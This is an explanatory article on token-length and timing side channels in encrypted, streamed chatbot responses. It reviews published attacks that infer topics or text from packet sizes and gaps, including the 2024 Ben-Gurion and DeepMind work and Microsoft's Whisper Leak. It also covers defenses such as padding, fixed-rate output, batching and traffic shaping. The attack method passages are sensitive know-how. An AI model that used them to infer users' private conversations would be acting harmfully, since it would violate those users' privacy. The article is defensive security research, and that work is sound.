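# Defenses against timing and token-length leaks in streamed language model responses

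## Why encrypted streaming leaks, and the first padding fix (March 2024)

Chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude send their answers over encrypted connections, a piece at a time, while the model is still writing. Encryption hides the words but not the size of each piece or when it arrives. Researchers have shown that size and timing can be enough to work out what a conversation is about, and sometimes what the answer said. Security engineers call this kind of leak a side channel, because the information escapes through by-products of the system, such as size and timing, rather than through the content itself. Since early 2024, model providers and researchers have tried to close it by padding the pieces, grouping them, sending them at fixed intervals or mixing in dummy traffic. These defenses use more bandwidth, slow the response, or both.

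### Tokens, streaming and what TLS leaves visible

A language model generates text one token at a time. A token is often a whole word together with the space before it, but sometimes only part of a word ("tokenize" can split into "token" and "ize"). Punctuation marks usually get their own tokens. The model must generate each token before it can start on the next, so a long answer takes a while. Most services therefore stream the answer so that users can start reading before it is finished. The server sends each token, or a small group of tokens, as soon as it is generated, in a message called a chunk.

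Chunks travel under TLS (Transport Layer Security), the protocol that protects most web traffic. Some encryption methods work on 16-byte blocks and round each message up to the next full block, which blurs its length a little. AES-GCM and ChaCha20, two ciphers in common use, turn each byte of text into one byte of ciphertext and need no rounding. McDonald and Bar Or (2025), in *Whisper Leak*, a study from Microsoft, put the consequence in one line:

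size of ciphertext = size of plaintext + C

C is a constant. AES-GCM contributes exactly 16 bytes to it, according to *An Interface and Algorithms for Authenticated Encryption* (McGrew, 2008). Those bytes are a tag that lets the receiver detect tampering. TLS 1.3, the current version, adds one byte for the content type and a five-byte header. None of these sizes depends on the text, so anyone who knows C can subtract it.

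TLS 1.3 includes padding as an optional remedy. Under the current standard, the Internet Engineering Task Force's *RFC 9846* (2026), a sender may append zero bytes to a message before encrypting it, and an observer cannot directly tell the padding from the text. When and how much to pad is up to the application. According to an appendix, robust defenses against traffic analysis will probably slow connections and increase traffic.

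*Mitigating a token-length side-channel attack in our AI products*, a post by the web infrastructure company Cloudflare, demonstrates the leak with a small example. Cloudflare's engineers asked a Llama 2 model about Portugal and recorded the encrypted reply. The first packet was 95 bytes long and carried "Port" (four characters), and the next was 93 bytes long and carried "ug" (two characters). Subtracting the text leaves 91 bytes of overhead in each packet, so an observer could infer, without decrypting anything, that a 97-byte packet carried six characters.

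The attacker doing this subtraction is a network observer, someone on the same Wi-Fi, at the internet provider or further along the route, who can see the size, time and direction of packets but can't decrypt or change them. The observer can work out the length of each token from the chunk sizes, and how long the server took over each chunk from the gaps between them. That time depends partly on the text, particularly where a service uses speculative decoding, in which a method that needs little compute drafts several tokens and the main model accepts or rejects them together, so predictable passages come out faster. The observer can also measure the whole answer's length, in bytes or chunks, and its total duration. McDonald and Bar Or cite earlier work by Zhang and colleagues in which the overall response time, a rough guide to the number of tokens, revealed the target language of a translation.

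It helps to consider sizes, gaps and totals separately, because a defense can hide one without changing the others.

### What the 2024 attack recovered

The leak reported in March 2024 involved only chunk sizes. In *What Was Your Prompt?*, Weiss, Ayzenshteyn and colleagues (2024) examined 16 assistant services. Eleven leaked token lengths, three possibly did, and Google's Bard and GitHub Copilot did not. Several services, including ChatGPT, sent the whole answer so far with every new token, but this did not protect them, because the difference in size between one message and the next is the length of the newest token.

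The group, at Ben-Gurion University in Israel, then trained a language model to translate a list of token lengths into an English sentence. One-character tokens are almost always punctuation, so they roughly mark the sentence breaks. The group trained the model on more than half a million GPT-4 answers, which mattered a great deal because assistants tend to open their replies with stock phrases.

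In their March preprint, Weiss and colleagues reported accurately reconstructing 29% of responses and inferring the topic of 55%, the figures that Cloudflare quoted. They revised these to 27% and 53% in the final version, for the USENIX Security conference that August. Both sets of figures cover only the opening segment of an answer, roughly its first sentence, although the abstract refers to "responses". Over whole responses, they inferred the topic 38% of the time.

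The threshold for getting the topic right was also fairly low: a similarity score above 0.5. The group checked this threshold by asking 100 people whether reconstructed sentences captured the content or topic of the originals. In one pair that passed, the original was about foods that help with mental focus and productivity, while the reconstruction was about foods that help with weight loss and inflammation. It is debatable whether that counts as a breach of privacy.

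The main test also favored the attacker because the text was English, nothing was padded, and the test questions resembled the training questions. When Weiss and colleagues switched to topics outside the training data, the rate for opening segments fell from 53% to 28%. When they trained the translator on general text instead of GPT-4 answers, the rate fell to 5%. On captured traffic from four OpenAI and Microsoft services, the rate ranged from 18% to 53%. The lowest figure came from OpenAI's API (its interface for programmers), which happened to send tokens in pairs. Still, identifying the topic of more than a quarter of openings on subjects outside the training data is a bad leak in a service that people consult about private matters such as health and divorce.

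Weiss and colleagues recommended three defenses:

- Random padding adds filler of random length to each message. The cost is bandwidth.
- Grouping tokens, also known as token batching, puts several tokens in each message. The cost is that the text appears less promptly.
- Sending the complete response at once removes the individual token lengths altogether. The user loses the live feedback that makes a slow model bearable.

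They did not quantify any of these downsides. They also list extra bandwidth as a drawback of sending responses whole, which is odd because one large message should have far less overhead than hundreds of small ones.

The group had contacted the vendors around 1 February 2024. Most patched their systems within a month, and several asked for advice on the fix. Perplexity, Writesonic, CKSource and Anthropic did not answer messages sent over six weeks. The group disclosed the leak publicly on 14 March, in coordination with Cloudflare, whose post explains the company's own patch in some detail.

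### Cloudflare's "p" field

Cloudflare chose random padding, which its engineers considered the simplest of the recommendations. They began with Workers AI, the company's service for running models for developers. Workers AI streams each chunk as a small object in JSON, a plain-text format made of named fields. The "response" field holds the new text. The engineers added a field named "p", for padding, and filled it with a string of random length instead of padding the text itself with spaces.

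Clients needed no change because a program reading the stream looks up "response" by name and can ignore the extra padding field. Users saw the same text as before. If spaces had been added to the text instead, they would have been visible to every client, and someone would have had to remove them.

The post includes a sample of a padded stream. Counting characters in it, with a leading space as part of the token, gives this:

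| Token | Length of token | Length of filler | Sum, which the observer can measure |
|---|---|---|---|
| portugal | 8 | 37 | 45 |
| is | 3 | 10 | 13 |
| a | 2 | 29 | 31 |
| southern | 9 | 2 | 11 |
| European | 9 | 8 | 17 |
| country | 8 | 15 | 23 |
| located | 8 | 35 | 43 |

The shortest token, "a", produces one of the larger messages, and "southern" produces the smallest. The filler in the sample is the alphabet followed by digits, in order. Using predictable text does no harm because the encryption covers the filler too, and only its length has to be unpredictable.

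Cloudflare then extended the idea to AI Gateway, a proxy between a developer's application and whichever model provider the developer uses. The gateway pads every streamed response that passes through it, so a customer gets the protection even if the provider hasn't fixed the leak. This padding covers only the stretch from the gateway to the user, where an eavesdropper on café Wi-Fi would sit. Between the provider and the gateway, the chunks have only the padding the provider added, if any, a limit the post doesn't dwell on.

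Cloudflare's engineers had some doubts about the attack. They reproduced the examples in the researchers' test notebook, but found that the accuracy "varied immensely" on other responses and models. They also noted that an attacker cannot check a guess against the real text, and so cannot tell a nearly perfect reconstruction from one that gets only the conjunctions right. They had seen no malicious use, but they judged the risks "not negligible" and patched the vulnerability.

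### The arithmetic of random and fixed padding

Cloudflare wrote that with the filler in place, "the attacker essentially loses the required input signal". That is about right for a single token. The post doesn't give the distribution of filler lengths, so suppose, for illustration, that each filler is equally likely to be any length from 0 to 36 characters.

In the earlier example, ignoring the few constant bytes that the "p" field itself adds, "Port" now produces a packet of 95 to 131 bytes and "ug" one of 93 to 129. Sizes from 95 to 129 are equally likely for both. They make up 35 of each token's 37 possible sizes, so about 95% of the time an observer learns nothing from the packet's size about which of the two it carried. More generally, the filler obscures token length because its own length has a standard deviation of √((37² − 1)/12), or about 10.7 characters, while a typical token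 is only four or five characters long.

The noise partly cancels over a whole answer. McDonald and Bar Or use an average of 4.52 characters per token, so a 200-token answer has about 900 characters. The filler averages 18 characters per message, or about 3,600 over 200 messages. An observer who knows the scheme can add up the message sizes and subtract the 200 envelopes and 3,600 characters of filler to estimate the answer's length. Random errors grow with the square root of the number of messages, so the standard deviation of the estimate is 10.7 × √200, or about 150 characters. The observer therefore gets the length of a 900-character answer right to within 150 characters roughly two times in three. For an answer four times as long, the error doubles, but the relative error falls from about 17% to about 8%.

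The same padding would protect a service less if it resent the whole answer so far with every token. The last message would contain the full text and only one piece of padding, so an observer could estimate the answer's total length to within 18 characters.

With fixed padding, the server instead fills every chunk to the same size, so adding up message sizes can't recover the token lengths. The observer can still count the messages. At 4.52 characters per token, 200 messages with one token each suggest a total of about 900 characters again. Random padding also leaves this count visible, which gives the observer a second way to estimate the total. To obscure the count, a service has to vary the number of tokens per chunk or send chunks that contain no tokens.

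Random padding averaging 18 characters adds about a fifth to the size of packets like the 95-byte one in Cloudflare's capture. The overhead of fixed padding depends on the length the server pads to. Padding every token to 36 characters adds about 31 characters on average. Padding to 16 adds between 11 and 12, which is less than the random scheme adds, and it hides individual lengths better. However, the server must either split the occasional token longer than 16 characters or send it with its extra length visible.

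Neither kind of padding changes the time at which each message leaves the server, so an observer who records only arrival times sees the same gaps between chunks and the same overall duration as before the fix. When McDonald and Bar Or tested a similar random filler in 2025, their classifier still detected some signal, which they thought most likely came from timing patterns and cumulative sizes.

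## Fixed-rate output and token batching against timing leaks (late 2024)

If a server took the same time to generate every token, the gaps between chunks would reveal little beyond the server's load. Generating text with one pass through the model per token comes fairly close to this. By 2024, however, providers were adopting faster methods whose speed depends on the text, and padding can't hide changes in speed.

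### Why easy text arrives in bursts

Speculative decoding saves time because a large model can check several drafted tokens in a single pass, about as quickly as it could generate one. A typical round, as *Faster LLM Inference via Sequential Monte Carlo* (2026) sets it out, goes like this:

1. A small draft model writes the next few tokens, say five, one after another.
2. The large model, called the target, scores all five in one pass.
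3. The server goes through the draft in order and keeps each token with probability min(1, p/q), where p is the probability the target gives that token and q is the probability the draft model gave it.
4. At the first rejection, the server discards that token and everything after it, and draws a replacement from a distribution that corrects for the draft model's errors.
5. If all five tokens survive, the target adds a sixth from the same pass.

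If the draft model gave "Lisbon" a 60% chance and the target gives it 90%, the server always keeps it. If the target gives it only 30%, the server keeps it half the time. The finished text follows exactly the same probabilities as if the target had worked alone, so the speedup doesn't reduce quality. According to *Secure Speculative Decoding for Large Language Models* (2026), serving programs such as vLLM, TensorRT-LLM and SGLang now include the method.

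Each round yields between one and six tokens, depending on how well the small model guesses what the large one would write. Suppose each drafted token survives with the same probability a, independently of the others. The average yield of a round is then

1 + a + a² + a³ + a⁴ + a⁵

which comes to 4.7 tokens when a is 0.9 and 2.0 when a is 0.5. With rounds of 60 ms, the predictable text would appear at 78 tokens a second and the harder text at 33.

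Some servers send the tokens of a round as separate packets in quick succession, so an observer can detect the burst from the timing, while others put the whole round in one packet, so the burst shows up in the packet's size. Padding every token to the same length doesn't fix the size leak, because a packet holding four padded tokens is still bigger than a packet holding one. Soleimani, Jia and colleagues (2025) reported that public services leaked through both timing and size.

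### The timing attacks of 2024

Carlini and Nasr (2024), in *Remote Timing Attacks on Efficient Language Model Inference*, used these bursts in an attack. They worked at Google DeepMind and told OpenAI about the attack in January 2024 and Anthropic in April. They first checked whether commercial models' speeds varied by comparing the time to produce the first 100 tokens on easy requests (counting to 100) and hard ones (writing a program to test for primes). The June 2023 release of GPT-4 was equally fast on both, while the April 2024 release of GPT-4 Turbo was twice as fast on the easy ones.

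Carlini and Nasr then trained classifiers on the gaps between packets. For GPT-3.5, a classifier could tell a request for the first 50 numbers from a request for 50 random numbers 94.7% of the time. For Claude 3 Opus, accuracy was initially only 60%, because Anthropic's server sometimes put several tokens in one packet, which scrambled the timing. But irregular grouping protects very little if an observer can count the tokens in each group, and here packet size revealed the count because each token came in its own JSON wrapper of about 150 bytes. Once they corrected for this, the classifier was right every time.

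Telling two known prompts apart is an easy test. In a more realistic test on the ChatGPT website, a classifier used the timing and size of a single response to tell medical questions from programming questions. It was right 79% of the time for GPT-4 and 82% for GPT-4o, compared with 50% for guessing. It also picked the right language out of ten a little under half the time.

These numbers describe services as they stood in 2024, and some went out of date quickly. A classifier trained on GPT-3.5 did no better than guessing after about a month, presumably because OpenAI had changed how it served the model. Accuracy on GPT-4 fell slowly, and accuracy on Claude held steady for the whole month. An attacker would have to keep retraining, which would be inconvenient but would do little to prevent the attack.

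### One message at every tick

Carlini and Nasr propose a defense that makes the timing of messages independent of how fast the model generates tokens. The server chooses a rate r and sends one message every 1/r seconds. If no token is ready, it sends an empty message. If several are ready, it sends one and queues the rest.

Suppose a model using speculative decoding has three tokens ready at 0 ms, one more at 60 ms and two more at 120 ms. The table shows what the server sends with a 20 ms tick and with a 40 ms tick.

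| Time | 20 ms tick | 40 ms tick |
|---|---|---|
| 0 ms | token 1 | token 1 |
| 20 ms | token 2 | |
| 40 ms | token 3 | token 2 |
| 60 ms | token 4 | |
| 80 ms | empty | token 3 |
| 100 ms | empty | |
| 120 ms | token 5 | token 4 |
| 140 ms | token 6 | |
| 160 ms | | token 5 |
| 200 ms | | token 6 |

The faster clock sends eight messages for six tokens, a third more than necessary, and no token waits longer than 40 ms. The slower clock sends no extra messages, but tokens 3 and 6 each leave 80 ms late. Its delay also grows over longer answers, because this model produces two tokens per 60 ms round on average, or one every 30 ms, so a 40 ms clock falls another 10 ms behind with every token. By the end of a 500-token answer, the user would be waiting an extra five seconds.

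Carlini and Nasr calculated the same trade-off from real GPT-4o timings in several languages. Sending a message every 10 ms added essentially no delay but increased bandwidth by 50% to 300%. At one message every 80 ms, at least 90% of the messages carried real text, so the extra bandwidth fell below 10%, but they estimated the added delay at 4 to 13 ms per token.

The 80 ms result is hard to reconcile with the 10 ms one. A 10 ms clock sends 100 messages a second, so an overhead of 50% to 300% implies that between 25 and 67 of them were real. An 80 ms clock sends only 12.5 a second. With one token per message, the queue would grow throughout the response, and each token would add at least 40 ms to the delay. A provider would want to repeat this measurement before choosing a slow clock. If the server puts several tokens in each message to keep up, it must also pad all messages, including empty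 ones, to a common size, or the number of tokens leaks again.

Carlini and Nasr say the defense stops the attacks completely. That follows from the design, since gaps that never vary carry no information, but they measured only the overhead and did not run their classifiers on the protected traffic. Fixed-rate output also still reveals an answer's length by showing when it ends, which their attacks deliberately did not use. For example, they used only the first 400 packets of each website response.

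McDonald and Bar Or prefer to inject dummy packets at random intervals, arguing that constant timing slows the delivery of tokens, while bandwidth is usually cheap for a provider. Sending packets at short fixed intervals largely avoids this delay. If a packet goes out every 10 ms, the overhead is nearly all bandwidth too.

### Padding and grouping whole rounds

Wei, Abdulrazzag and colleagues (2024) at the University of Toronto studied servers that send each round as a single packet in *When Speculation Spills Secrets*. They imagined an eavesdropper trying to learn which of 50 questions a patient had asked a medical chatbot. Guessing would be right 2% of the time. They recorded the packet sizes for each question up to 30 times, trained a classifier on them, and tested it on five new recordings per question.

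They tested the attack on several kinds of speculative decoding. BiLD uses a small draft model. LADE has no separate draft model and reuses word sequences that the target model has already produced. REST looks up likely continuations in a store of earlier conversations. In one version of the test, the attacker had trained on the exact questions, and in another, every question began "What are the symptoms of". In the hardest version, the patient's questions were rewordings of the ones the attacker knew.

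Padding each token to the same length, the obvious fix for the leak of March 2024, was not enough. With the models set to low randomness, the classifier still identified 40% to 50% of the exact questions for LADE and about 80% for BiLD. The group then padded the whole packet, either to a fixed 1,024 bytes or by a random amount between 0 and D bytes. For the exact questions, at a higher randomness setting, the accuracy was as follows:

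| Method | No padding | D = 6 | D = 12 | D = 24 | D = 48 | Fixed, 1,024 bytes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LADE | 65.6% | 25.6% | 13.6% | 8.4% | 3.6% | 3.2% |
| BiLD | 49.2% | 26.8% | 11.6% | 5.2% | 4.8% | 2% |
| REST | 100% | 90.4% | 75.6% | 48% | 27.2% | 2% |

Fixed padding reduced the classifier's accuracy to or near chance. Random padding worked about as well for LADE and BiLD but not for REST, whose patterns barely change between runs. Even at D = 48, the classifier identified 27% of the exact questions and 34% of the "symptoms" questions. Wei and colleagues don't make clear whether they retrained it on padded traffic, as a determined attacker would, so the results may overstate how well the defenses work. The classifier also used only packet sizes, so an accuracy of 2% doesn't rule out leaks through timing.

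Counting only the bytes of text, the paper reports that fixed padding makes the payload 230 times larger, against 5 to 9 times for random padding at D = 48. Cloudflare's packets also carried 91 bytes of overhead around each token. With that overhead included, padding four or five bytes of text to 1,024 makes the packet about 12 times larger, while random padding at D = 48 adds only about a quarter. The 1,024 bytes also allow for as many as 128 tokens in a round, but a server that drafts five tokens never sends more than six. At 16 bytes per token, padding to 96 bytes would roughly double the packet, which looks acceptable for a text service.

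Wei and colleagues also tried token batching, which holds back the output of 3 to 20 rounds and sends it together. At 20 rounds, the attacker's lowest accuracies on known questions were 9.2% for LADE, 11.2% for BiLD and 52% for REST. Batching adds no extra bytes, but if a round takes 60 ms, the text appears in chunks 1.2 seconds apart.

They also suggested, but did not test, spreading each round's tokens over separate packets, capping the number per round and carrying any excess forward. This is close to fixed-rate output.

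It matters whether a provider hides packet sizes or timing first. On a remote vLLM server, Wei and colleagues identified 77.6% of questions from packet sizes but only 14.4% from timing, which fell to 6.4% when they simulated a busy server. Pouryousef, Lopez and colleagues (2026) found a smaller gap in *A Large-Scale Benchmark and Risk Assessment of Traffic Analysis Attacks*. Their classifier used response traffic to sort requests to ten open models into six categories, such as code, math and summaries, with 67.4% accuracy, compared with 16.7% for guessing. Accuracy was still 59.0% without packet-size measurements and 60.1% without timing measurements, so hiding only one leaves most of this leak in place. The test without timing measurements still included some measures of rate that partly depend on timing.

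### From small batches to no streaming

Batching is really a scale. At one end, the server sends every token separately, and at the other it sends the whole answer at once, which is what turning streaming off means. For a 500-token answer from a model that steadily produces 50 tokens a second, the waits work out like this:

| Tokens per message | Messages | Longest wait for a token | Average wait |
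|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 500 | 0 | 0 |
| 5 | 100 | 80 ms | 40 ms |
| 500 | 1 | 9.98 s | 4.99 s |

The last token arrives at the same moment in every row. A batch of five delays the first words by only 80 ms, which few people would notice, but it doesn't add much privacy. In Microsoft's 2025 tests, batches of five only slightly weakened a topic classifier.

Batching can still leak information, partly because batches can differ in timing or size. If the server waits for a fixed number of tokens, the time between batches reveals how quickly the model produced them. If it waits for a fixed number of rounds, as in Wei and colleagues' test, the timing is steadier, but the size of each batch reveals how many tokens the model produced. Sending batches at fixed times and padding them to a fixed size prevents both leaks, and makes batching the same defense as fixed-rate output.

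With streaming off, an observer sees only the answer's total size and total time. *Time Will Tell* (Zhang, Saileshwar and Lie, 2024) showed that these can be enough for an attack when the attacker already knows what kind of task the model is doing.

Their main example is translation. Models need more tokens for the same amount of text in some languages than in others, and generation time is roughly proportional to the number of tokens. Dividing the size of an answer by the time it took therefore gives a rough signature of the language. After watching 50 requests to a server that handled one request at a time, an attacker could identify the target language with an average precision of 76% to 83%, depending on the model. Precision was 100% for Chinese and Russian on all three models. A single request reveals much less. For one model, which handled ten languages, precision fell to 48% even when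 the attacker knew the exact token count.

Zhang and colleagues also studied models that sort a text into one of two classes and explain the choice. Explanations for one class tend to be longer, so an attacker can use response time to guess the result. Against GPT-4o over the internet, these guesses were right 74.7% of the time, compared with 50% for chance. However, the example answers in the prompt exaggerated the difference in length, and the attacker had to send its own requests to track the server's speed. Response time correlated only loosely with token count on GPT-4o (0.37), compared with 0.99 or more for models on the researchers' own machine.

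Open-ended chat reveals less to an observer, but in Pouryousef and colleagues' benchmark, an observer could still identify the category of request 37% of the time from the volume of the response alone.

To hide a response's total size and duration, a service has to make short answers as large and as slow as long ones. Zhang and colleagues estimated that matching the slowest language would make responses from the translation model Tower take 93% longer on average, because Korean needs about twice as many tokens as the other languages. For the other two models, the increase was around 13%. Padding the text to match the longest language would also increase its size by 67% to 108%. Response lengths vary far more in general chat. At 50 tokens a second, a one-line reply that takes one second would have to take ten seconds to match a 500-token answer.

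The group also tried telling the model to write a 60-word explanation. This cut the attack's success rate on GPT-4o from 88.2% to 61.9%, but on Google's Gemma 2 the rate barely changed, going from 79.3% to 80.3%.

### Traffic shaping with a stated guarantee

Sabzi, Vora and colleagues (2023) built *NetShaper*, a general system that offers an adjustable compromise between a constant stream and an unprotected one. Sabzi and colleagues presented it at the USENIX Security conference in 2024. NetShaper collects outgoing data in a queue. At regular intervals it measures the queue, adds random noise to the measurement, and sends that many bytes. If the noisy number is larger than the queue, NetShaper adds dummy bytes to make up the difference. If it is smaller, some of the real data waits.

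The noise provides a guarantee called differential privacy, which researchers first developed for publishing statistics from databases. A randomized procedure M is (ε, δ)-differentially private if, for any two similar inputs d and d′ and any set R of possible outputs,

P[M(d) ∈ R] ≤ e^ε · P[M(d′) ∈ R] + δ

Here the inputs are two streams of traffic, and the outputs are what an observer sees on the network. When ε is small, anything the observer sees is almost as likely to have come from one stream as from the other. With ε = 1, the likelihoods differ by a factor of at most about 2.7. The small number δ allows for rare failures. The guarantee holds whatever the attacker knows, including how the defense works, so it doesn't depend on which classifier someone tested.

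"Similar" has a precise meaning too. In any time window of a chosen length, the two streams may differ by at most Δ bytes, added up over the intervals. The noise in each interval then needs a standard deviation of

σ = (Δ/ε) · √(2 ln(1.25/δ))

With δ at one in a million, that is about 5.3 × Δ/ε. Hiding a difference of 100 bytes, or about 22 tokens of text, at ε = 1 requires adding noise of around 530 bytes in every interval. The guarantee also weakens as the stream goes on, because each interval leaks a little more.

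Sabzi and colleagues tested NetShaper on video and web traffic, not on language models. A classifier that recognized 99% of 40 unprotected videos failed against shaped traffic for values of ε up to about 1,000. They acknowledge that even ε = 200 is far too large to give a meaningful guarantee. Modest noise was enough to defeat the classifiers of the time, but a meaningful guarantee would have required much more. For ε = 1 over four measurements, the noise had to be about 60 times larger than for ε = 200.

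Later work has tried to reduce the overhead of general shaping. *Defending against Traffic Analysis Attacks with Flexible In-Network Obfuscation* (2026) reports that splitting packets and inserting extra ones cut attack accuracy by up to 96% with about a fortieth of the bandwidth of earlier defenses.

The main obstacle to using NetShaper for a chatbot may be that it needs an endpoint on each side of the connection, to add the dummy bytes and strip them out. A company could install an endpoint at its network gateway, but someone using a chatbot over café Wi-Fi would need one on their own device, for example inside a VPN program.

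## Obfuscation fields in provider APIs and Microsoft's tests (2025)

In 2025, OpenAI, Microsoft and Mistral each added a field of filler to their streamed messages, as Cloudflare had done the year before. This fix was much simpler than NetShaper and needed no new software on the user's device.

Four providers made fixes in 2025 after a warning from two Microsoft researchers, McDonald and Bar Or. In January, the two began studying whether an observer could recognize a chosen topic from packet sizes and timing, without trying to recover any of the text. They called the attack Whisper Leak. They started notifying providers in June and held back their paper until November to give vendors time to respond. OpenAI and xAI made fixes in August, Mistral in September, and Microsoft in October for the models it hosts on its Azure cloud platform. Other providers declined, for various reasons, and several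 never replied despite repeated messages. McDonald and Bar Or don't name these providers. They report notifying 28 providers, but this may be a slip, since the 28 models they tested came from only 11.

### What the providers added

OpenAI named its field "obfuscation". In September 2026, OpenAI's *Chat* reference for developers still listed it as included in streamed chunks by default. Developers can remove it by setting include_obfuscation to false, which OpenAI suggests doing to save bandwidth if they trust the network between their application and OpenAI's servers. *Class ResponseCreateParams.StreamOptions*, a page in OpenAI's Java library documentation, lists the same option for the newer Responses API.

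Switching off obfuscation saves little data, because the filler is short and every chunk already repeats the response's ID, timestamp and model name. It also means trusting the network, which is hard to justify when traffic crosses the public internet, although a company with a private connection might reasonably do so. The developer chooses the setting, and the application's users usually won't know which one it uses.

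OpenAI's description leaves the length of the filler unclear. The company writes that random characters "normalize" the size of the chunks, which suggests padding them toward a common size, but McDonald and Bar Or describe filler of random length. Padding to a common size hides token lengths better than adding filler of random length.

Azure copied OpenAI's field, according to Microsoft's blog post announcing the research. Mistral's field has a similar effect and is called "p", the name Cloudflare had used. McDonald and Bar Or report that xAI "addressed the issue" but don't describe how.

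Microsoft does not credit Amazon, Anthropic or Google with fixes, but their streams may still be protected. Amazon probably pads the messages it streams from its Bedrock service, because some open-source programs that read the stream delete a field called "p" from each message. AWS's *ConverseStream* reference, which covers streaming from Bedrock, listed no padding field in June 2026. If Amazon was already padding messages when McDonald and Bar Or recorded their traffic, that might help explain why its Nova models were among the hardest to attack.

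It is less clear whether Anthropic pads its streams. Its documentation describes a stream as a sequence of named events, with the text sent in "content_block_delta" events. In *How streaming LLM APIs work*, the software developer Simon Willison recorded a stream from Claude 3 Sonnet, a 2024 model. Several messages had extra spaces before the final brace, from two to about fifteen. These spaces would work as padding because programs that read JSON ignore them, but they could also be a by-product of how the server wrote its messages.

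McDonald and Bar Or said in a December 2025 podcast that Google's Gemini sends text about half a sentence at a time. They think providers that group tokens probably do so to reduce network traffic or screen updates, not for privacy.

### How Microsoft tested the attack

McDonald and Bar Or chose the legality of money laundering as the topic an observer might be looking for. They had a language model write 100 versions of a question about it, such as "Is it illegal to engage in money laundering?", and sent each version to each model 100 times. They mixed these with 11,716 unrelated questions from Quora, each sent once. This produced up to 21,716 recordings per model, which took about a week to collect on a rented cloud machine.

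Microsoft's researchers inserted extra spaces into the questions so that no two requests were identical. Otherwise, a provider might have answered a repeated question from its cache, and the classifier could have learned to spot the faster reply instead of the topic.

For each reply, Microsoft's researchers recorded the size of every encrypted message and the time gap since the previous one. They trained three kinds of classifier on these sequences: LightGBM, which combines many decision trees; an LSTM, a neural network designed for sequences; and a version of BERT, a small language model, that processed sizes and gaps as if they were words. They held out 20 of the 100 phrasings for testing and repeated the whole procedure five times with different splits.

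The score they used, AUPRC, is the area under the curve that plots precision against recall at every threshold for flagging a conversation. Precision is the share of flagged conversations that are about the topic, and recall is the share of conversations about the topic that the classifier flags. Lowering the threshold raises recall but usually lowers precision. A perfect classifier scores 100%. Guessing scores the share of test conversations that are about the topic, which was about 46% here, so a score of 71% is only about 25 points better than guessing.

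Seventeen of the 28 models scored above 97% with the best classifier, and 13 of those scored at least 98%. McDonald and Bar Or write that 17 exceeded 98%, but their results don't support this. Despite any changes OpenAI made after the 2024 disclosure, packet sizes alone still gave a score of 98.3% for GPT-4o-mini on its API. Timing alone was much less informative for most models. On Claude 3 Haiku, neither sizes nor timing alone gave more than 80.1%, but the two together gave 91.2%.

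The choice of questions made the classifier's job easier. Most of the target questions asked whether money laundering is illegal, so their answers probably had a lot in common, while the unrelated questions covered topics such as rainbows and coding bootcamps. A real observer would also need to distinguish money laundering from tax evasion or insider trading, which could produce similar answers. In an informal trial, Bar Or asked about money and about laundry machines, and the classifier correctly ignored both, but neither topic is very close to money laundering.

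The attack also works without the whole answer. In a live demonstration, the classifier often classified the topic as money laundering while the reply was still arriving, so hiding only the reply's total length would not have stopped the attack.

### Three defenses, one stubborn model

McDonald and Bar Or tested random padding by recording new traffic from GPT-4o-mini on Azure with and without the obfuscation field. They simulated the other two defenses by altering recordings of the same model from OpenAI. For batching, they merged every five messages into one. For packet injection, they added dummy packets at random intervals, similar in size to the real ones. In each case the classifier used both sizes and timing.

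| Defense | Traffic | AUPRC before | AUPRC after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random padding | Azure, real | 97.5% | 92.9% |
| Batches of five tokens | OpenAI, simulated | 98.2% | 94.8% |
| Packet injection | OpenAI, simulated | 98.1% | 93.3% |

These results look poor partly because McDonald and Bar Or chose GPT-4o-mini, which was both very exposed to the attack and resistant to the defenses. For most of the other models they tried, batches of five removed most of the risk. They don't know why GPT-4o-mini was different.

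In the main test, the same type of classifier scored only 91.3% on *unpadded* traffic from Azure's GPT-4o-mini, lower than the 92.9% it scored on padded traffic in the new recordings. So the difference between two recordings of one service was larger than the effect of the padding. Comparing the two new recordings with each other is still fair, since McDonald and Bar Or collected them in parallel, but the 92.9% score could differ in another recording. They appear to have trained the classifier on padded traffic, as an attacker who knew about the defense would. However, they report the padding result only for LightGBM, and BERT had done slightly better on this model in the main test.

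Unlike padding, packet injection adds dummy packets between the real ones, which disguises both the gaps between real packets and the number of tokens. The client has to recognize and discard the dummies. This need not be difficult, since the Anthropic stream that Willison recorded includes a "ping" event with no text in it. To serve as dummies, such events would have to match the real messages in size and arrive often.

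In the simulation, the average interval between dummy packets was half that between real packets, so there were about two dummies for every real packet. This increased total traffic to two to three times the original, but the method delays no tokens.

The effectiveness of injection varied a great deal. With a classifier that used only sizes, injection cut the score from 90.0% to 72.1% for xAI's Grok 3 mini and from 87.8% to 70.8% for DeepSeek R1 on Azure, but the score for Gemini 1.5 Flash rose from 81.0% to 81.7%. With a classifier that used only timing, the largest reduction was just under eight points.

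Random injection is limited because its randomness partly cancels out over a long answer, as it does with random padding. Suppose a model produces 200 tokens at a steady speed, one per packet, and the server adds about 400 dummies. If the intervals between dummies vary about as much as their average length, the number of dummies will typically be within 20 of 400. An observer who knows the scheme can estimate the number of tokens by dividing the total number of packets by three, and the estimate will be within about seven of the true number roughly two times in three. To hide the answer's length, the server would have to keep sending dummies after the answer ends.

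### Why a few points can matter

A fall in AUPRC from 97.5% to 92.9% nearly triples the shortfall from a perfect score, from 2.5 points to 7.1. Errors that barely affect AUPRC when nearly half the test conversations are targets can also make an attack ineffective when targets are rare.

If there are N unrelated conversations for every one about the target topic, then

precision = recall / (recall + N × false alarm rate)

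McDonald and Bar Or projected their results to N = 10,000. For GPT-4o-mini on Azure, which scored 93.4% without padding in the main test, they projected a precision of 100% at 5% recall but only 2.3% at 10% recall. They don't list the number of false alarms behind these projections, but one false alarm in a test with 2,343 unrelated questions, a fifth of the 11,716, would produce the 2.3% figure.

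The table applies the same calculation to an observer watching a million unrelated conversations and 100 about money laundering.

| Recall | Target conversations flagged | False alarms in the test (inferred) | False alarms per million | Projected precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 5 | 0 | 0 | 100% |
| 10% | 10 | 1 | 427 | 2.3% |
| 20% | 20 | 3 | 1,280 | 1.5% |
| 50% | 50 | about 30 | about 13,000 | 0.4% |

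Raising recall from 5% to 10% finds five more real cases but adds more than 400 false ones, too many for an agency that wanted to investigate everyone it flagged. By contrast, the attack on GPT-4o-mini through OpenAI's own API, with an AUPRC of 98.6%, had a projected precision of 100% even at 50% recall. The AUPRC gap between the two services is about as large as the reductions that the defenses achieved, so a drop of a few points could reduce the share of target conversations caught from half to one in twenty.

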